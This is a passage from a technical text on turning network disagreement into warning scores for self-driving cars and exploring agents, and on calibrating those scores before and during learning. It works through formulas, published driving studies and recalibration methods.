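| Evidential outputs | One | The network can learn its own evidence count | Loss doesn't fix the split between noise and ignorance | Fast control, after testing on unfamiliar states |
| Any of these on the last layers only | One full run, then repeats of the top layers if the method samples | Fixed features keep what matters | Blind to differences the features discard | Large camera networks whose features have stopped changing |

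## Turning network disagreement into a warning score

Most of the methods above produce several outputs for each camera image, one from each sampled network. An alarm needs a single number, the warning score, which should rise when the car ought to be careful. Designers must choose a formula that combines the outputs into this score, and they must also choose what the networks predict, such as steering angles, future reward or the probability of a crash. In the driving tests published so far, the choice of prediction seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

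### Formulas for disagreement

Suppose $T$ sampled networks receive the same image. The simplest score is the variance of their steering angles, calculated with the same formula as for Monte Carlo dropout. Some driving networks choose among classes of steering angle instead of returning a number. Network $t$ then gives class $c$ a probability $p_t(c)$, and the average over the networks is $\bar p(c)$. In their 2018 driving study, Michelmore and colleagues computed three scores from these probabilities.

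The variation ratio is the share of networks that depart from the most popular choice. If $f$ of the $T$ networks give their highest probability to the most popular class,

$$\text{variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c} \bar p(c)\,\ln \bar p(c)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. The averaging hides whether the spread comes from disagreement between networks or from indecision within each one. Mutual information removes the indecision by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks:

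$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

In the 2019 driving tests, Michelmore and colleagues added a score that they call real-time decision confidence. It is the posterior probability that a sampled network chooses nearly the same action as the one the car is about to take:

$$\eta = P\big(|f(o,w) - \pi(o)| \le \epsilon\big)$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the chosen action for image $o$, $f(o,w)$ is the action of a network with sampled weights $w$, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. The share of sampled networks whose actions are within $\epsilon$ of the chosen action estimates $\eta$, and in this case a low value is the warning. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the most popular class as the chosen action, $\eta$ is $f/T$, or one minus the variation ratio, so the improvement comes from the tolerance.

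The formulas can give very different answers for the same pair of networks. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road and the sensible options are 10° left and 10° right. If one network puts all its probability on left and the other puts all its probability on right, the averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the predictive entropy is $-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 = 0.693$. Each network's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is also 0.693. If both networks give left and right equal probability, the average and the predictive entropy are the same, but each network's own entropy is 0.693, and subtracting it leaves a mutual information of zero. The table adds two more cases. Ties go to the left, angles are in degrees, and the variance is taken between the networks' mean angles.

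| The two networks | Variance | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Decision confidence, within 1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain of left, one certain of right | 100 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Both evenly split between left and right | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| One 51% left, one 51% right | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| One certain of 2°, one certain of 2.25° | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |

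Predictive entropy is 0.693 in every row, although only the top row describes a serious disagreement. It is therefore a bad warning score for an exploring agent whose training rewards randomness. On a familiar road with two equally good lines, such an agent would produce the pattern in the second row and trigger an entropy alarm every time it passed. The variation ratio is unreliable for near ties, because a difference of two percentage points can change a network's top choice.

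Mutual information handles the near tie well but fails on the bottom row, where the networks differ by a quarter of a degree. It ignores which classes are neighbours, so it treats 2° and 2.25° as no more alike than left and right. Decision confidence, however, can miss a large disagreement. If one network gives left 99% and another gives it 51%, both choose left and decision confidence is perfect, while the mutual information is 0.19. It makes sense to use both measures, as the 2019 tests did, with mutual information as an extra check when decision confidence was high.

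Mutual information also depends on the number of samples, since $T$ networks can't produce a value above $\ln T$, which is 1.61 for an ensemble of five and 4.85 for 128 dropout runs. A threshold tuned for one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Averaging two good answers into a bad one

The car also needs a single angle to steer by. The average can point straight at an obstacle, as in the earlier example, because it is the angle that minimises the expected squared error. Suppose half the networks would pass a parked car 10° to the left and half 10° to the right. The expected squared error of steering at angle $a$ is

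$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, straight into the parked car. Every one of the sampled networks would have missed it. The variance of 100 does signal a problem, and so does decision confidence. With a tolerance of 2° it is zero, because no sampled network chose anything close to straight ahead. A controller that takes the most likely class instead, as in the 2019 tests, goes round one side with a confidence of about one half.

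This can happen in reinforcement learning too. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) separately trained several policies on a simulated swimming task. A policy picked at random earned a reward of about 171, but averaging the actions of four policies earned only 0.4. Presumably each policy had learned a different stroke, and their average did not move the swimmer. On a walking task, averaging lowered the reward only slightly, from 445 to 436, so the damage depends on how differently the policies solve the task.

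The swimmer example shows a problem with disagreement scores as well as with averages. The policies could all swim, yet they could still disagree strongly about the next movement in familiar water, so a high score doesn't always mean the situation is unfamiliar.

### Scoring the action, the value or the harm

Lütjens and colleagues argue against scoring uncertainty about the action, even though the action is the easiest output to score because every policy produces one. They reason that a policy's action reflects several objectives at once, so uncertainty about the action mixes the uncertainties about all of them and doesn't single out collisions.

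Suppose a robot has to cross an empty square with a lamp post in the middle. Half the sampled networks favor passing the post on the left and half on the right because their estimates of which way is quicker differ. The variance of the steering angle is high, although there is no danger. If a pedestrian is near the shortest route, all the networks may still favor that route because it saves so much time, even though their estimates of the chance of a collision, if computed, would range from 2% to 40%. The variance of the steering angle is then zero, although a warning would be useful.

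In a simulation with one robot and one moving obstacle, Lütjens and colleagues trained networks to predict the probability of a collision for each of 11 candidate headings, and a planner used the mean and variance of these predictions to pick one. The networks learned from the robot's own experience, including its collisions, but the researchers tested the warning score after training. The score, which was the sum of the 11 variances, averaged 0.36 in conditions like those in training, 0.82 with noise added to the obstacle's observed position and speed, 1.37 with the velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing, and 2.41 with the position hidden. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the sum can't go much above 2.75, which means the networks disagreed almost completely when the position was hidden.

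The score was a better guide to novelty than to harm. With observations missing, it was five times its normal level, yet a robot that ignored uncertainty collided about as often as one that used it. The score also did not rise significantly when networks trained with cooperative pedestrians were tested with uncooperative ones, a change a person would probably consider important. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may have produced overconfident estimates, or that uncooperative walking may have resembled the training data because distant cooperative pedestrians also move in straight lines.

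The main advantage of scoring the action is that it doesn't require examples of harm. A network that predicts collisions has to learn from collisions or near misses, but disagreement about steering can appear even when the data contains no crashes. This disagreement also measures uncertainty in the network that is driving, whereas a separate collision predictor may generalise well to an image even when the policy does not. For a driving network trained only to imitate people, steering may be the only output available to score.

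A third option is to measure disagreement about estimated value. Unlike a steering angle, estimated value includes the penalty for crashing, but it also includes progress and whatever else the designers reward. Sampled networks may disagree widely about the value of a long empty road just because a lot of reward is still to come. Hoel and colleagues divided the spread by the mean for their truck, which corrects for the size of the value but still mixes safety with the other objectives.

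Bykovets and colleagues compared warning scores based on actions with scores based on value estimates. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy alongside a network that estimates value, using only experience from the current policy. Their main method was Masksembles, which resembles dropout but uses a small fixed set of patterns of dropped units, so the network contains a few overlapping sub-networks. The action score was the average standard deviation of the raw action outputs across four sub-networks, and the value score was the standard deviation of their value estimates.

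The team tested whether a score could pick out unfamiliar states. For four simulated bodies that had learned to run or swim, they created these states by changing the gravity, the friction or the body's dimensions. For four Atari video games, they used recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

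Averaged over the eight tasks, Masksembles had an AUC of 0.77 with both the policy score and the value score, while dropout and ordinary ensembles had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.63 with either. Whether the score used actions or values therefore made little difference on average, although it mattered on some tasks. The formula used to compute the score mattered a great deal. On the Atari games, the best AUC for the entropy of the averaged policy was between 0.45 and 0.53 per game, no better than guessing. Bykovets and colleagues had expected this, since two actions may be equally good and PPO often includes a bonus for random behaviour. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier et al., 2020) had proposed entropy because the existing uncertainty-based detector applied only to agents that learn values. Disagreement between sub-policies can also be used for agents that don't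 learn values, and it seems to work better than entropy.

Some results were much worse than guessing. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the value score had an AUC of 0.31 with dropout and 0.17 with an ensemble. It was usually higher in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones, so an alarm based on it would go off mostly at the wrong times. This may be partly because the value score also rose when the ant was off the ground, as it is at the start of every episode. The ant's actions make little difference in mid-air, so there is little to make the sub-networks' outputs agree.

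The ensembles' poor results limit the earlier case for them. PPO is meant to learn from an agent's own recent actions, but the four ensemble members shared their data, so each had to learn largely from the others' actions. On a running task, the ensemble scored 713 while an ordinary PPO agent scored 3,057. These ensembles had no random priors, and Bykovets and colleagues note that ensembles have done better with algorithms that learn from stored past experience. The truck result used that kind of algorithm. For PPO, Masksembles looks like the safer choice.

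With PPO, familiar states can also become unfamiliar, because the policy trains only on recent experience and can forget how to handle states it no longer visits. A good score should therefore rise on a bend that the car once drove well but hasn't driven for a while. Whether these scores do so during training is unknown, because Bykovets and colleagues tested finished policies and didn't use uncertainty while training them. They also labelled states as unfamiliar rather than harmful, so an AUC of 0.77 doesn't directly measure how well a score would prevent accidents.

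### The 2018 crash-prediction study

The 2018 study by Michelmore and colleagues compared scores with driving mistakes. The networks learned by imitation and stayed fixed during the tests, so no exploration took place. The team collected 24,496 images from the car's front camera in a driving simulator from the teaching company Udacity, about a third of them from a dataset Udacity had released. They set aside a random fifth for testing and enlarged the dataset by mirroring each image and reversing its steering angle. The car drove at about 15 miles per hour.

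They trained two versions of PilotNet. The regression network returned a steering angle, and the classification network chose among 200 classes, each covering a quarter of a degree between 25° left and 25° right. Both processed every image 128 times with dropout switched on. An ordinary desktop computer could do this fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six frames per second. Both networks drove poorly, with the regression network crashing about twice a lap and the classification network up to once. The classification network picked the exact class 67% of the time, and its errors were often only a few classes wide.

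In the first test, the team drew each predicted steering angle on its image as a straight line representing about three seconds of travel. They labelled 200 random test images by hand, calling the angle unsafe if the line ended off the road. The AUC was 0.64 for the variance of the regression network and 0.77 for the mutual information of the classification network. Mutual information also did better than predictive entropy and the variation ratio on the classification network. A mutual information threshold of 0.612 flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

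The gap between 0.64 and 0.77 can't be attributed to the two formulas alone, because the scores came from different networks that made different mistakes. The comparison among the classification scores is fairer and agrees with the worked example, since mutual information is the one that removes each network's own uncertainty.

The second test was closer to what a warning system needs. The team let the car drive until it crashed, then compared the score a set number of seconds before the crash with the score at the same interval before moments of normal driving. The score separated the two groups most clearly at three seconds. At that interval, a mutual information threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the cases that ended in a crash and 28% of those that did not.

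The 73% and 28% figures summarize the evidence better than the early threshold crossings in a table of the first five crashes. In that table, the score first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact, and the most pronounced peak in mutual information came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before. But if 28% of ordinary moments are above the threshold, so are an average of 1.7 of the six frames in each second of safe driving. Unless these frames come in long clusters, the score would probably cross the threshold at some point in any seven seconds of driving, whether or not a crash followed.

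Even those figures are probably optimistic. Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds from the same curves that supplied the detection rates, and report no separate test set for them. They used one simulator at one low speed, 15 miles per hour, at which a car travels about 20 metres in three seconds. They list five crashes without giving the total. They also split the images at random, and neighbouring frames of a drive look almost the same, so many test images must have had a near twin in the training set. The hand-labelled test therefore measured mistakes on familiar roads more than ignorance of new ones. Michelmore and colleagues call their results preliminary.

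### A constant that swamps the variance

The variance in the 2018 study also contains a term that makes its size meaningless. The formula was

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - \bar y)^2$$

where $y_t$ is the steering output on run $t$ and $\bar y$ is the mean output. The second term is the disagreement between dropout runs. The first is supposed to be the variance of the noise in the data, and $\tau$, its inverse, is the precision. The reported precision was 0.00328, so the formula adds $1/0.00328 \approx 305$ to the score of every image.

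Adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect the AUC of 0.64, but the size of that number is questionable. The paper reports a root-mean-square prediction error of 0.1107 for steering but doesn't give the units. The mean squared error is therefore about 0.012, which includes both the noise in the data and the network's own mistakes. If the error and the variance use the same units, the supposed noise variance of 305 is about 25,000 times larger than this total. In degrees, a variance of 305 would mean a standard deviation of 17.5° for a car that can steer at most 25° either way. On a scale from −1 to 1, which is common for steering commands, no set of outputs could have a variance above 1.

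A tenfold rise in disagreement, from 0.01 to 0.1, would raise the score only from 304.89 to 304.98, so an alarm set to trigger when the score doubled would not go off.

The source of the problem is the formula for the precision,

$$\tau = \frac{l^2 p}{2N\lambda}$$

in which $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The length scale $l$ is a number that the designer picks to describe how quickly the right answer changes from one input to another. Michelmore and colleagues set it to 0.01 because that gave the highest accuracy in a search. With $l = 1$ and everything else the same, the added constant would have been 0.03 instead of 305. For ranking images the constant can simply be left out. To get a meaningful size, it is better to estimate the noise from errors on held-out data, as recalibration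 methods do.

### Driving tests since 2018

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared how well dropout and ensembles anticipate failures, using uncertainty scores computed while a simulated car drove. The ensembles detected most of the failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. This is far better than the 28% false positives in the other study, though the two studies defined failures differently.

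Tests from 2025 use larger planners, which output a path for the next few seconds rather than a steering angle. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Plain entropy works badly on so many options because thousands of them are nearly identical, like the 2° and 2.25° networks in the table above. *Centaur* instead takes 100 candidate paths, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, adds up the scores in each group and computes the entropy over the five groups.

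They tested this cluster entropy on 12,146 frames of recorded driving and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path scored zero on the benchmark, which happened in 15.6% of frames. An alarm set at half the maximum entropy caught 62.8% of the failures, with an accuracy of 73.6%. An alarm that never went off would have been 84.4% accurate, because most frames aren't failures. Accuracy is a harsh measure for rare events, though, and the published rates imply that about a third of the flagged frames were real failures, twice the share among all frames. Grouping the paths helped only a little, since entropy over the 100 ungrouped paths caught 61.7% of failures with an accuracy of 70.4%. The 100 candidate paths were also chosen partly by how well paths scored on the test set, which may make both results look better than they should.

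Cluster entropy comes from one network, so it can't distinguish a familiar fork in the road from a situation unlike any in its training data. Sima and colleagues mainly use it to adjust the planner's weights during driving so that the entropy falls. This raised the benchmark score from 90.3 to 92.6 out of 100, in tests where the planned paths did not affect what happened next. An adjusted planner may choose better paths, but its low entropy is weaker evidence of safety, because the adjustment lowers entropy whether or not the chosen path is right.

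*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a planner that controlled a car in the CARLA simulator. A diffusion model, a type of network that can generate many outputs for one input, proposed a set of paths, and a simple rule adjusted the driving based on how much the paths differed. The rule raised the driving score by only 1.7%. The paths can also differ because the human drivers in the training data made different choices, so the spread of the paths doesn't measure only missing data.

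The most informative comparison is in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), because it tests action scores and harm scores on the same planner. The team trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision. Its inputs were the planner's internal features and, in the stronger version, the positions of other road users relative to the planned path. The data were recordings of real driving, so the labels didn't require real crashes. A plan counted as a collision if it would have come within a metre of another road user's recorded position. About 8% of the plans of UniAD, one of the four planners tested, met this definition.

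| Score for UniAD's plans | What it measures | AUC | Share of alarms that were right when catching half of all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Spread of the planned end points | 0.64 | 13% |
| Rule | Overlap between the plan and the predicted paths of others | 0.79 | 58% |
| Ensemble of five | The same overlap rule, combined over five planners | 0.82 | 59% |
| RiskMonitor, stronger version | Learned probability of a collision | 0.90 | 63% |

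Dropout's AUC happens to match the 0.64 that steering variance reached in 2018 on a very different planner with real images. The overlap rule, which uses no uncertainty estimate, did much better because it looks for collisions. Combining the rule over five planners raised the AUC slightly on UniAD. On VAD, another planner, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.70, slightly below the plain rule's 0.72, while RiskMonitor reached 0.91. These results support Lütjens and colleagues' objection, since the score based only on the spread of the plan was by far the weakest. In a separate simulation of deliberately dangerous scenes, braking when RiskMonitor raised an alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

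Such a monitor would be harder to use with an exploring agent. Xiong and colleagues kept the planner frozen, but each update to a learning policy changes the internal features that the monitor takes as input, so the monitor would need retraining too. The test recordings also came from the same dataset as the training recordings, and covered different stretches of driving on the same kind of roads. RiskMonitor predicts risk, and its prediction on a first wet bend would be an extrapolation. A designer could train several monitors and treat disagreement between them as a second reason to slow down, which would measure uncertainty about the harm itself.

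## Calibrating the score before and during exploration

A warning score can rank dangerous moments above safe ones without showing how dangerous any of them is. Suppose the mutual information at the wet bend is 0.6. If a crash follows such readings one time in fifty, slowing down may be enough, but if it follows one time in two, the car should probably stop. Calibration estimates how often a crash follows each score. This is fairly routine for a fixed network on familiar roads, but much harder for a policy that is still learning, because the crash rate for a given score can change with every update.

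### What the score should predict

Calibration compares a prediction with something that happens later, so designers first have to choose the outcome.

| Outcome | When it becomes known | Drawback for an exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | At once, if someone supplies the correct angle | Usually nobody can |
| Next state | One step later | Doesn't separate harmful states from harmless ones |
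| Return, the total future reward | At the end of the episode | Mixes harm with progress, and depends on later actions |
| Violation within $H$ steps | At most $H$ steps later | Rare, and also depends on later actions |

Steering error suits imitation because the data contain a human driver's angle for every image. Reinforcement learning has no such label, so the car on the private road had no correct angle to compare with the one it chose. On a bend with two equally good lines, there isn't a single correct angle.

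The most direct outcome for safety is a violation within a fixed horizon, so the label $y_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs in the $H$ steps after time $t$, and 0 otherwise. A short horizon gives labels quickly but may leave no time to brake, while a long one labels the present moment 1 for mistakes the car makes much later. The score doesn't have to start out as a probability. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, point out that recalibration can begin from any number that rises and falls with confidence. Mutual information would work if somebody has recorded how often violations followed each level of it.

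Epistemic uncertainty is missing from the table because nobody can observe its true value. Let $f$ be the correct prediction for a given state, $\hat y$ the network's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f-\hat y)^2$$

We can't tell from a single outcome $y$ how much of the error came from noise. Driving the same bend fifty times would let us estimate $\sigma^2$ well, but the second term would then be the network's actual mistake on that bend. Epistemic uncertainty is instead the range of mistakes that the training data left plausible, so two cars with different training data can report different epistemic uncertainties for the same bend and both be right.

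Calibration therefore tests the forecast as a whole. The two evidential networks described earlier would score the same on calibration because their forecasts were identical, yet they split the variance differently between noise and ignorance, so a well-calibrated forecast is no evidence that its "epistemic" part is right.

### Four ways to measure calibration

The natural test for a forecast of a number, such as the car's position one second from now, is interval coverage, meaning that about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals. Let $F_t(y)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome at time $t$ will be at most $y$. Kuleshov and colleagues call a forecast calibrated if, for every probability $p$, a share $p$ of the outcomes falls at or below the predicted $p$-quantile, $F_t^{-1}(p)$.

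For violations, a reliability diagram does the same work. It groups the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $B_s$ holds $|B_s|$ of the $N$ predictions,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_s - \text{average prediction}_s\big|$$

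The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between each predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Consider a drive of 1,000 steps.

| Predicted risk | Steps | Violations expected | Violations observed | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 9 | 1 percentage point | 0.009 |
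| 30% | 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 percentage points | 0.030 |

The ECE of 0.039 means that the risk estimates are off by about four percentage points on average, but in the group where a warning matters, the true danger is twice the stated one. A controller set to stop the car when the stated risk exceeds 50% would let all 100 risky steps go ahead. The ECE is low because it weights each bin by its number of steps, and most steps are easy. If the car had driven 9,000 easy steps with the same one-point gap, the ECE would have dropped to 0.013 with no improvement in the risky group. Merging the two original bins would lower it from 0.039 to 0.021, because the overestimate in one would cancel part of the underestimate in the other.

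A forecast can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for spotting risky steps. The drive had 69 violations, so predicting 6.9% at every step would be perfectly calibrated, but no step would stand out. This constant forecast has a worse Brier score (0.064) than the original forecast (0.042). A forecast of 1% and 60%, the actual violation rates in the two groups, scores 0.033. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) breaks the Brier score down into the variability of the outcomes, minus how well the forecast separates risky cases from safe ones, plus the calibration error. For the original forecast, this gives $0.0642 - 0.0313 + 0.0091 = 0.0420$.

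The Brier score is insensitive to errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events, as Ovadia and colleagues mention. If an event happens 1% of the time, predicting 0.1% understates the danger tenfold but adds less than 0.0001 to the score.

Averaging within a bin can also hide rare dangers. Suppose the 900 steps at 2% had ended in exactly 18 violations, putting the bin on the diagonal. Ten of those steps might have been on wet bends and led to nine violations, with the other nine spread over the remaining 890 steps. The actual risk on wet bends would then be 90% rather than the stated 2%, but neither the diagram nor the ECE would show this.

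In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a good overall calibration figure doesn't guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical groups. They recommend reporting calibration separately by type of hazard, time horizon and predicted severity. This is sound advice, but it only works for hazards that someone has thought to list, and uncertainty signals were appealing because they might work without such a list.

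### Correcting the numbers after training

Recalibration leaves the network alone and fits a simple correction to its outputs, preferably on data that the network didn't train on. For numerical predictions, the simplest correction is variance scaling, which multiplies every predicted variance $\sigma_i^2$ by the same factor:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

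If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, $s^2$ is 4 and every interval doubles in width. The factor corrects the intervals' average width but leaves their relative widths unchanged.

Variance scaling wouldn't fix the steering variances in the 2018 driving study by Michelmore and colleagues, for example, because it would shrink the large added constant and the differences between images by the same factor. The intervals for the easiest and hardest images would still be almost equally wide, so they would lack what Kuleshov and colleagues call sharpness. A useful forecast is calibrated and also as narrow as the situation allows, so its width has to vary.

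Temperature scaling does a similar job for classifiers. It divides the network's raw class scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 spreads them apart. The usual choice is the $T$ that gives the held-out outcomes the highest probability.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number and can't correct the 1,000-step example. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, it divides the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by $T$. The 30% group's log-odds are −0.85 but should be +0.41, for a true risk of 60%. Dividing by a positive $T$ can't change the sign, so the stated risk stays below 50% at every temperature. Platt scaling, an older method, can also add a constant to the log-odds. Multiplying them by 1.64 and adding 1.80 turns 2% into 1% and 30% into 60%. The fit is exact because there are two numbers to choose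 and two groups to match. With more groups, some error would usually remain.

The calibrated regression of Kuleshov and colleagues can fix more complicated distortions. For each held-out example, the method computes $F_t(y_t)$, the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. It counts how often these values fall below each level $p$. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecast's 95% mark, that mark should be relabelled 80%. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function $R$ to these frequencies, and the system then uses $R(F_t(y))$ in place of $F_t(y)$.

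Kuleshov and colleagues tested this correction on eight standard datasets with fixed models, so the tests involved no driving or exploration. Their calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. The correction lowered this error for a dropout network on all eight datasets, from a range of 0.043 to 0.205 down to a range of 0.015 to 0.065. Uncorrected concrete dropout and five-member ensembles had higher error than the corrected dropout network on every dataset. For a Bayesian linear model, the correction slightly raised the error on two of the eight.

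Kuleshov and colleagues recommend a separate calibration set, but they fitted the correction on the training data and reported no significant overfitting. This makes their results less reassuring for large driving networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and its errors on them would then poorly predict its errors on the road.

None of these corrections can improve a poor ranking, because each applies an increasing function to the score and so preserves the order, apart from possible ties. A steering variance with an AUC of 0.64 keeps that AUC after recalibration, although its values can now be interpreted.

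### Recalibrating while the agent learns

In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) built this correction into the learning loop. Their agents learn a model that predicts the results of each action, and use it to plan. In every round, the agent acts and adds the results to its data. The algorithm then splits the data into a training set, used to train the model, and a calibration set, used to fit the correction. The agent plans its next round with the corrected model.

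They tried three kinds of task. The first was a contextual bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one option from a list and receives a reward. The algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible reward, so an overconfident estimate can make it permanently ignore a good option. Calibration made no real difference on two synthetic datasets that fitted the algorithm's assumptions. On real data that didn't fit them, the average total reward over 2,000 choices rose from 208 to 604 on one dataset and from 558 to 678 on another, out of a possible 1,200.

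In the second task, an agent ordered perishable stock for a supermarket, using sales records for 100 products. The penalty was the number of items that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but couldn't buy. Calibration reduced it from 20,506 to 16,793, a drop of 18%, although the figure in the paper's text is 14%. Shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8% of the items shipped, but spoilage rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. This was a clear success under an objective that counted both equally. If spoilage had been the harm to avoid, the calibrated agent would have been more dangerous than the uncalibrated one. Better probabilities help an agent pursue whatever objective it has, so they make it safer only if that objective gives enough weight to harm.

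The third task was simulated robot control. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the calibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. Fewer steps could mean fewer chances to do damage, but Malik and colleagues measured reward throughout and didn't count safety violations. They argue, without testing it, that an agent that relies on a 90% interval is more likely to end up in a failure state if the interval contains the true outcome less than 90% of the time.

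They also prove that a calibrated model gives correct expected values. For individual predictions, the result holds only on average over the data distribution, so the model can still be wrong about particular actions. A forecast of 6.9% at every step of the 1,000-step drive would meet this condition but wouldn't help in choosing between braking and accelerating. In their robot experiments, they also corrected each component of the state separately. A model could therefore have calibrated intervals for a car's speed and for its position but still be wrong about how often the car is both fast and close to the edge.

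### Calibration on unfamiliar data

All these corrections assume that future data will resemble the calibration data. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, in a study that became a standard reference. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. The classifiers were fixed and took no actions. The table gives the median ECE across the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set with 1,000 classes.

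| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

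Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the most robust, and five members gave most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, dropout before the last layer did no better than an ordinary network, which is consistent with the earlier concern about features that discard the relevant difference. On a dataset of online advertisements with scrambled categories, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

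A correction learned on familiar data fails on unfamiliar data because the recalibration function's only input is the network's output. If the network outputs 2% on both a dry straight and a wet bend, the function returns the same corrected value for both.

The problem remains open in 2026. Wang and colleagues cite the 2019 results as a reason to check uncertainty estimates in the unusual conditions where they will guide decisions. They found few experiments in the work they examined that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the resulting plans. Someone designing a car that learns by exploring would have to run that experiment for their own car today.

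### When the policy changes its own data

Weather changes whether or not the car learns. A learning policy also shifts its own data with every update. Even a change for the better can spoil the calibration. In the 2018 driving study, one mutual information threshold flagged 73% of the moments three seconds before a crash and 28% of ordinary moments. If one moment in ten came before a crash, the chance that a flagged moment did so would be

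$$\frac{0.73\times 0.10}{0.73\times 0.10+0.28\times 0.90}\approx 22\%$$

If practice made crashes ten times rarer and the two detection rates stayed the same, the result would be 2.6%. The score would rank moments as well as before, but a recalibration done in the first week would overstate the danger almost ninefold. If the policy instead learned to drive faster, the same recalibration could understate the danger, which is the more worrying error.

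If the reliability curve is close to the diagonal on stored data but drifts away from it on new drives, the correction needs to be refitted after each substantial update, using fresh runs by the current policy that are kept out of training. Malik and colleagues refit after every round, but they pool the data from all rounds, so after ten rounds of equal length only a tenth of the calibration data comes from the latest policy. Giving recent data more weight makes the correction more current but noisier, because it relies on fewer examples.

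Collecting fresh runs also has a drawback, because the car has to drive with an unverified score. Wang and colleagues suggest testing each update first on a fixed set of scenarios, then letting the new version run without full control while engineers compare its predictions with what happens. This catches updates that damage something the old version did well, but it won't reveal much about roads that only the new policy would visit.

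Adaptive conformal methods adjust without waiting for a batch of new runs. Conformal methods in general set the width of an interval from the errors on held-out data, and their usual guarantee requires new cases to be interchangeable with the old ones. Adaptive versions change the width after every outcome instead. In one simple version, the interval at step $t$ extends a distance $w_t$ on either side of the prediction, and $e_t$ is 1 if the outcome falls outside it and 0 otherwise. The update is

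$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \gamma(e_t-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1°$, a miss widens the interval by 0.9° on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.1°, so the width settles where one outcome in ten is a miss. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows why this works under any conditions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha = \frac{w_{T+1}-w_1}{\gamma T}$$

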